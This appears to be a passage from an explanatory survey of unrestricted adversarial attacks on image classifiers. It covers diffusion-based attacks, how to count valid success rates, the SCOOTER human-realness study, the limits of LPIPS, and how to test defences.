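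In a second test, people saw an adversarial digit beside a real one and tried to pick out the artificial one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For attacks on the first classifier, people correctly identified the generated digits 76.8% of the time. PGD needed a pixel limit of 0.31 to reach a similar attack success rate against that classifier, and people identified its digits 92.9% of the time. The generated digits looked more natural than PGD's but were still recognisable as fakes.

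### Editing with diffusion models

Diffusion models produce far better photographs than the generators of 2018. They are trained to remove noise from images step by step. They can then turn pure noise into a new photograph, or turn a partly noisy version of an existing photograph into a variation of it. An attacker can interfere at several points in this process.

The tests by Fazlija and colleagues include three attacks called DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP. DiffAttack edits a photograph's latent code, which is a compressed internal representation of the image. It preserves the layout by keeping the model's attention maps close to their original values. These maps record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the text prompt. ACA, a content-based attack, also searches among latent codes and limits how far the code may move. AdvPP samples images with probability proportional to the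 product of two quantities. The first is high when the classifier gives the attacker's label. The second is high when the image still resembles the original photograph, and AdvPP computes it with a generative model fitted to harmless transformations of that photograph instead of a distance formula.

Other designs steer the denoising itself. *AdvDiff (2023)* adds adversarial guidance to a pretrained diffusion model that takes a class label, and reports better success and image quality than attacks based on adversarial generators. *ScoreAdv (2025)* nudges the result of each denoising step along the gradient of the classifier under attack. To keep the content of a reference photograph, a saliency map can mark the regions that matter most. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment (2025)* treats looking like the original and fooling the classifier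 as conflicting preferences, and handles them in separate stages because training on both at once is unstable.

Better image quality does not guarantee that an image still shows the original object. ACA fooled a hardened ResNet-50 on 42.8% of photographs, and 50 participants gave the results an average rating of −1.16. Fazlija and colleagues describe the images as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the input, often with the main object in an abstract form. Of the ACA images that participants rated, 53% also fooled all four other classifiers the researchers tried. The attack may be strong, or many of the pictures may no longer show the labelled object, in which case the classifiers made no mistake. Distinguishing between these explanations would require people to name the objects in the images.

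### Counting only valid successes

Suppose an attack makes one altered version of each of 100 photographs that a classifier labels correctly, and 90 of the altered versions fool the classifier. People who don't know the original labels then label those 90 images. They give the original label to 55, and for the other 35 they name something else or can't tell.

The raw success rate is 90%. The valid success rate counts only images that fool the classifier and keep their label, as a share of all attempts:

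valid success rate = 55 / 100 = 55%.

A third figure, 55/90 or 61%, is the share of successes that are valid. The 86.6% that Song and colleagues report is a figure of this kind, since all of their images had already fooled the classifier. It is not a success rate over all attempts, and the valid success rate would be lower if some searches ended without fooling the classifier. In the example, the 55% is the measure of risk to the classifier, since the 61% describes only the quality of the attack's output.

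With only 100 photographs, sampling error leaves a range of about 45% to 65% for the valid success rate. The measured rate also depends on the voting rule. If each judge names a perfectly clear image correctly 90% of the time, a majority of five will be right on 99% of such images, but three judges will all be right on only 73%. Requiring unanimity could therefore reduce the 55 valid images to about 40 with the same attack. Unanimity suits a contest like Brown and colleagues', where one undisputed image decides the result. A majority vote is better for estimating a rate, and mixing in unaltered photographs shows how often people disagree with the official labels even when an image hasn't been attacked.

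### SCOOTER: asking people whether an image is real

Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example more strictly than Brown's or Song's group does. The classifier must label the original image correctly and the altered version incorrectly, humans must give both the same label, and human raters must, on average, judge the altered version to be about as real as genuine photographs. Their SCOOTER procedure tests the last requirement. They argue that most earlier studies with human raters lacked enough participants, attention checks or suitable statistics.

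They recruited people through Prolific, a paid research platform, for an 18-minute session on a desktop computer at £9 an hour. Prolific screened out people who reported being colour-blind or not fluent in English. The remaining checks took place in the session:

- Participants had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly, one of which contained no digit.
- After an explanation with examples, they had to pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these by hand so as not to train people on any particular attack.
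- Six attention checks appeared among the main images. Three were badly corrupted photographs and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two meant exclusion.

In the first experiment, 74 of 128 people gave usable ratings. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 withdrew or had technical problems. Some people who failed the colour test probably had normal vision and overlooked the option to say they saw no digit.

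Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time and in random order. They didn't see an image beside its original, so they were judging whether it looked like an untouched photograph. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants instead judged whether two images were the same.

#### A test for sameness

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because finding no difference in an ordinary significance test is weak evidence that two groups are alike, since the study may have been too small. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that average ratings for real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points. It has two parts, one to rule out that real images score more than 0.2 points higher and one to rule out that altered images do. The researchers can call the attack imperceptible only if both parts succeed. Their statistical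 model accounts for each participant having rated a different selection of images.

The margin of 0.2 came from simulations. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average for real photographs varied. In the first experiment, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much a group's average can vary by chance, not how much visible tampering would matter in practice. The results were clear enough that the exact margin made no difference.

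#### What people noticed

The attack targeted a ResNet-50 hardened against L-infinity changes of 4/255. The original images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. The researchers had selected these by hand, excluding any with watermarks, filters or several labelled objects.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
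| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, made without access to the hardened classifier, had a gap of 1.01 but fooled it on only 3.6% of images.

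Participants rated images from the oldest and simplest attack, random colour shifts, better than those from two later colour attacks and DiffAttack. But the ranking depends on how often each attack succeeded as well as how visible its changes were, because participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP's images came from about 240 photographs, probably ones where a slight change was enough, while NCF's came from most of the collection. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which both attacks succeeded.

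AdvPP and ACA, whose fakes were harder to spot, also lowered people's trust in the genuine photographs, from around 0.9 or 1.0 to 0.59 and 0.72. Participants spent about eight seconds on each image in those experiments, compared with about six in most of the others.

The choice of classifier probably made the attacks look worse than they would against an undefended network. The participants also knew that some images were modified and had just seen examples, so they were more suspicious than someone scrolling past a picture. They were young (the median age was 29), and South Africans were overrepresented. These limitations are unlikely to explain gaps of one to nearly three points on a five-point scale, so the study is good evidence against claims that these attacks are imperceptible.

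The rule of Brown and colleagues permits obvious changes, so an attack can be valid under it despite a low realness score. A bicycle with purple wheels, for example, scores badly for realness but is still a bicycle. An image could also look perfectly real but show a different object. SCOOTER's definition requires the original label to remain correct, but its participants never named what they saw, so the success rates in the table are upper limits on the valid success rates. Asking participants "What does this picture show?" would provide the valid rates with little extra effort.

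A full study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a first screen that would cost at most about five dollars per attack. The model rated 96% of real photographs as real and 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but it recognised only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's as modified. It missed most of the images that people also found hardest, where a screen would be most useful. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

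### Where LPIPS comes in

The definition F(x) ≠ o(x) doesn't use LPIPS, and neither do the hue shifts or the generator search. An image generated from scratch has no original to measure a distance from. Other attacks use the metric as a penalty during the search. *Demiguise Attack* adds a learned perceptual distance to its loss, and one variant of DASH does the same with LPIPS. Researchers also use LPIPS after the search to score the quality of finished images.

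The last two uses don't combine well, because a search that lowers LPIPS may have exploited the metric's blind directions.

Even without that problem, LPIPS is a poor measure of how real an edited image looks. Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings of individual images with 15 automatic scores, including LPIPS. The best rank correlation for any of the 15, and so the upper limit for LPIPS, was 0.46 for hue and saturation shifts, 0.27 for DiffAttack and at most 0.17 for each of the other four attacks. The low correlations for NCF are partly due to noise, because its images averaged fewer than two ratings each. A shortage of ratings doesn't explain the best correlation of 0.10 for AdvPP, whose images averaged about ten ratings each.

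An unrestricted example can be valid even if its LPIPS value is large, because validity depends only on the label. Repainting a bus, replacing the street behind it or photographing it from the other side can change the features across most of the image. People still call it a bus, so any other label from a classifier is an error.

A small value doesn't make an example valid either, because LPIPS averages over positions and a label can depend on a small part of the picture. Suppose an attacker changes one digit on a speed-limit sign, which affects 2% of the positions in each of five layers. The squared difference at any position is at most 2, so the unweighted LPIPS distance, with the square root, is at most

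√(5 × 0.02 × 2) = 0.45.

This is below the limit of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues use, even if the features at those positions differ as much as possible. But the sign now shows a different speed, so a classifier that outputs the new speed is correct.

### Testing a defence without a formula

Adversarial training and measuring robust accuracy both rely on searching a set of allowed images. A program can't search all the images that people would call a bird, because no formula determines which images belong. Projected displacement is one attempt at such a formula, but it makes the errors described earlier. The alternative is to test parts of the set that a program can search and leave the rest to human attackers.

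Some families of changes are small enough to test almost completely. A hue and saturation shift has two settings, so testing 100 hues at each of 21 saturations takes 2,100 classifications per photograph. A defence that passes is probably safe from nearly every shift of this kind, provided people have checked which settings preserve the label. Larger families need a search. With a generator, the tester can search over z much as PGD searches over pixels, and the set of images g(z, y) does have a formula. But the generator's mistakes carry over into the test, as the digit 1 example showed, and the test misses any image the generator can't produce.

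Evaluations that use several families of attack should combine the results photograph by photograph, because the separate success rates don't determine the share of photographs on which at least one attack succeeds. If one attack has a valid success rate of 55% and another 40%, that share could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

A defence can also beat a fixed list of attacks without being robust. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three known attacks, and to show its limits they wrote a sham defence that stops two of them. It adds random noise to the image and reports only a yes or no for each class. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, which disrupts an attack that works by following the boundary. The yes-or-no outputs hide the small changes in confidence that the other attack uses to estimate a gradient. The underlying classifier is as fragile as before, and an attacker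 who knew about the defence could design around it. Each defence therefore needs to be tested with attacks written specifically against it.

An open contest with published code and a prize is useful because one valid image proves that a defence can fail, whatever method produced the image. Surviving for 90 days proves much less, because it depends on how many people tried, how skilled they were and how much money was at stake. It also gives no accuracy figure for comparing two surviving defences. Human judging limits the number of attempts, and the proposed rules allow each team ten images a day. A program can test millions in that time, so the contest works best after automatic searches have removed the easy failures.
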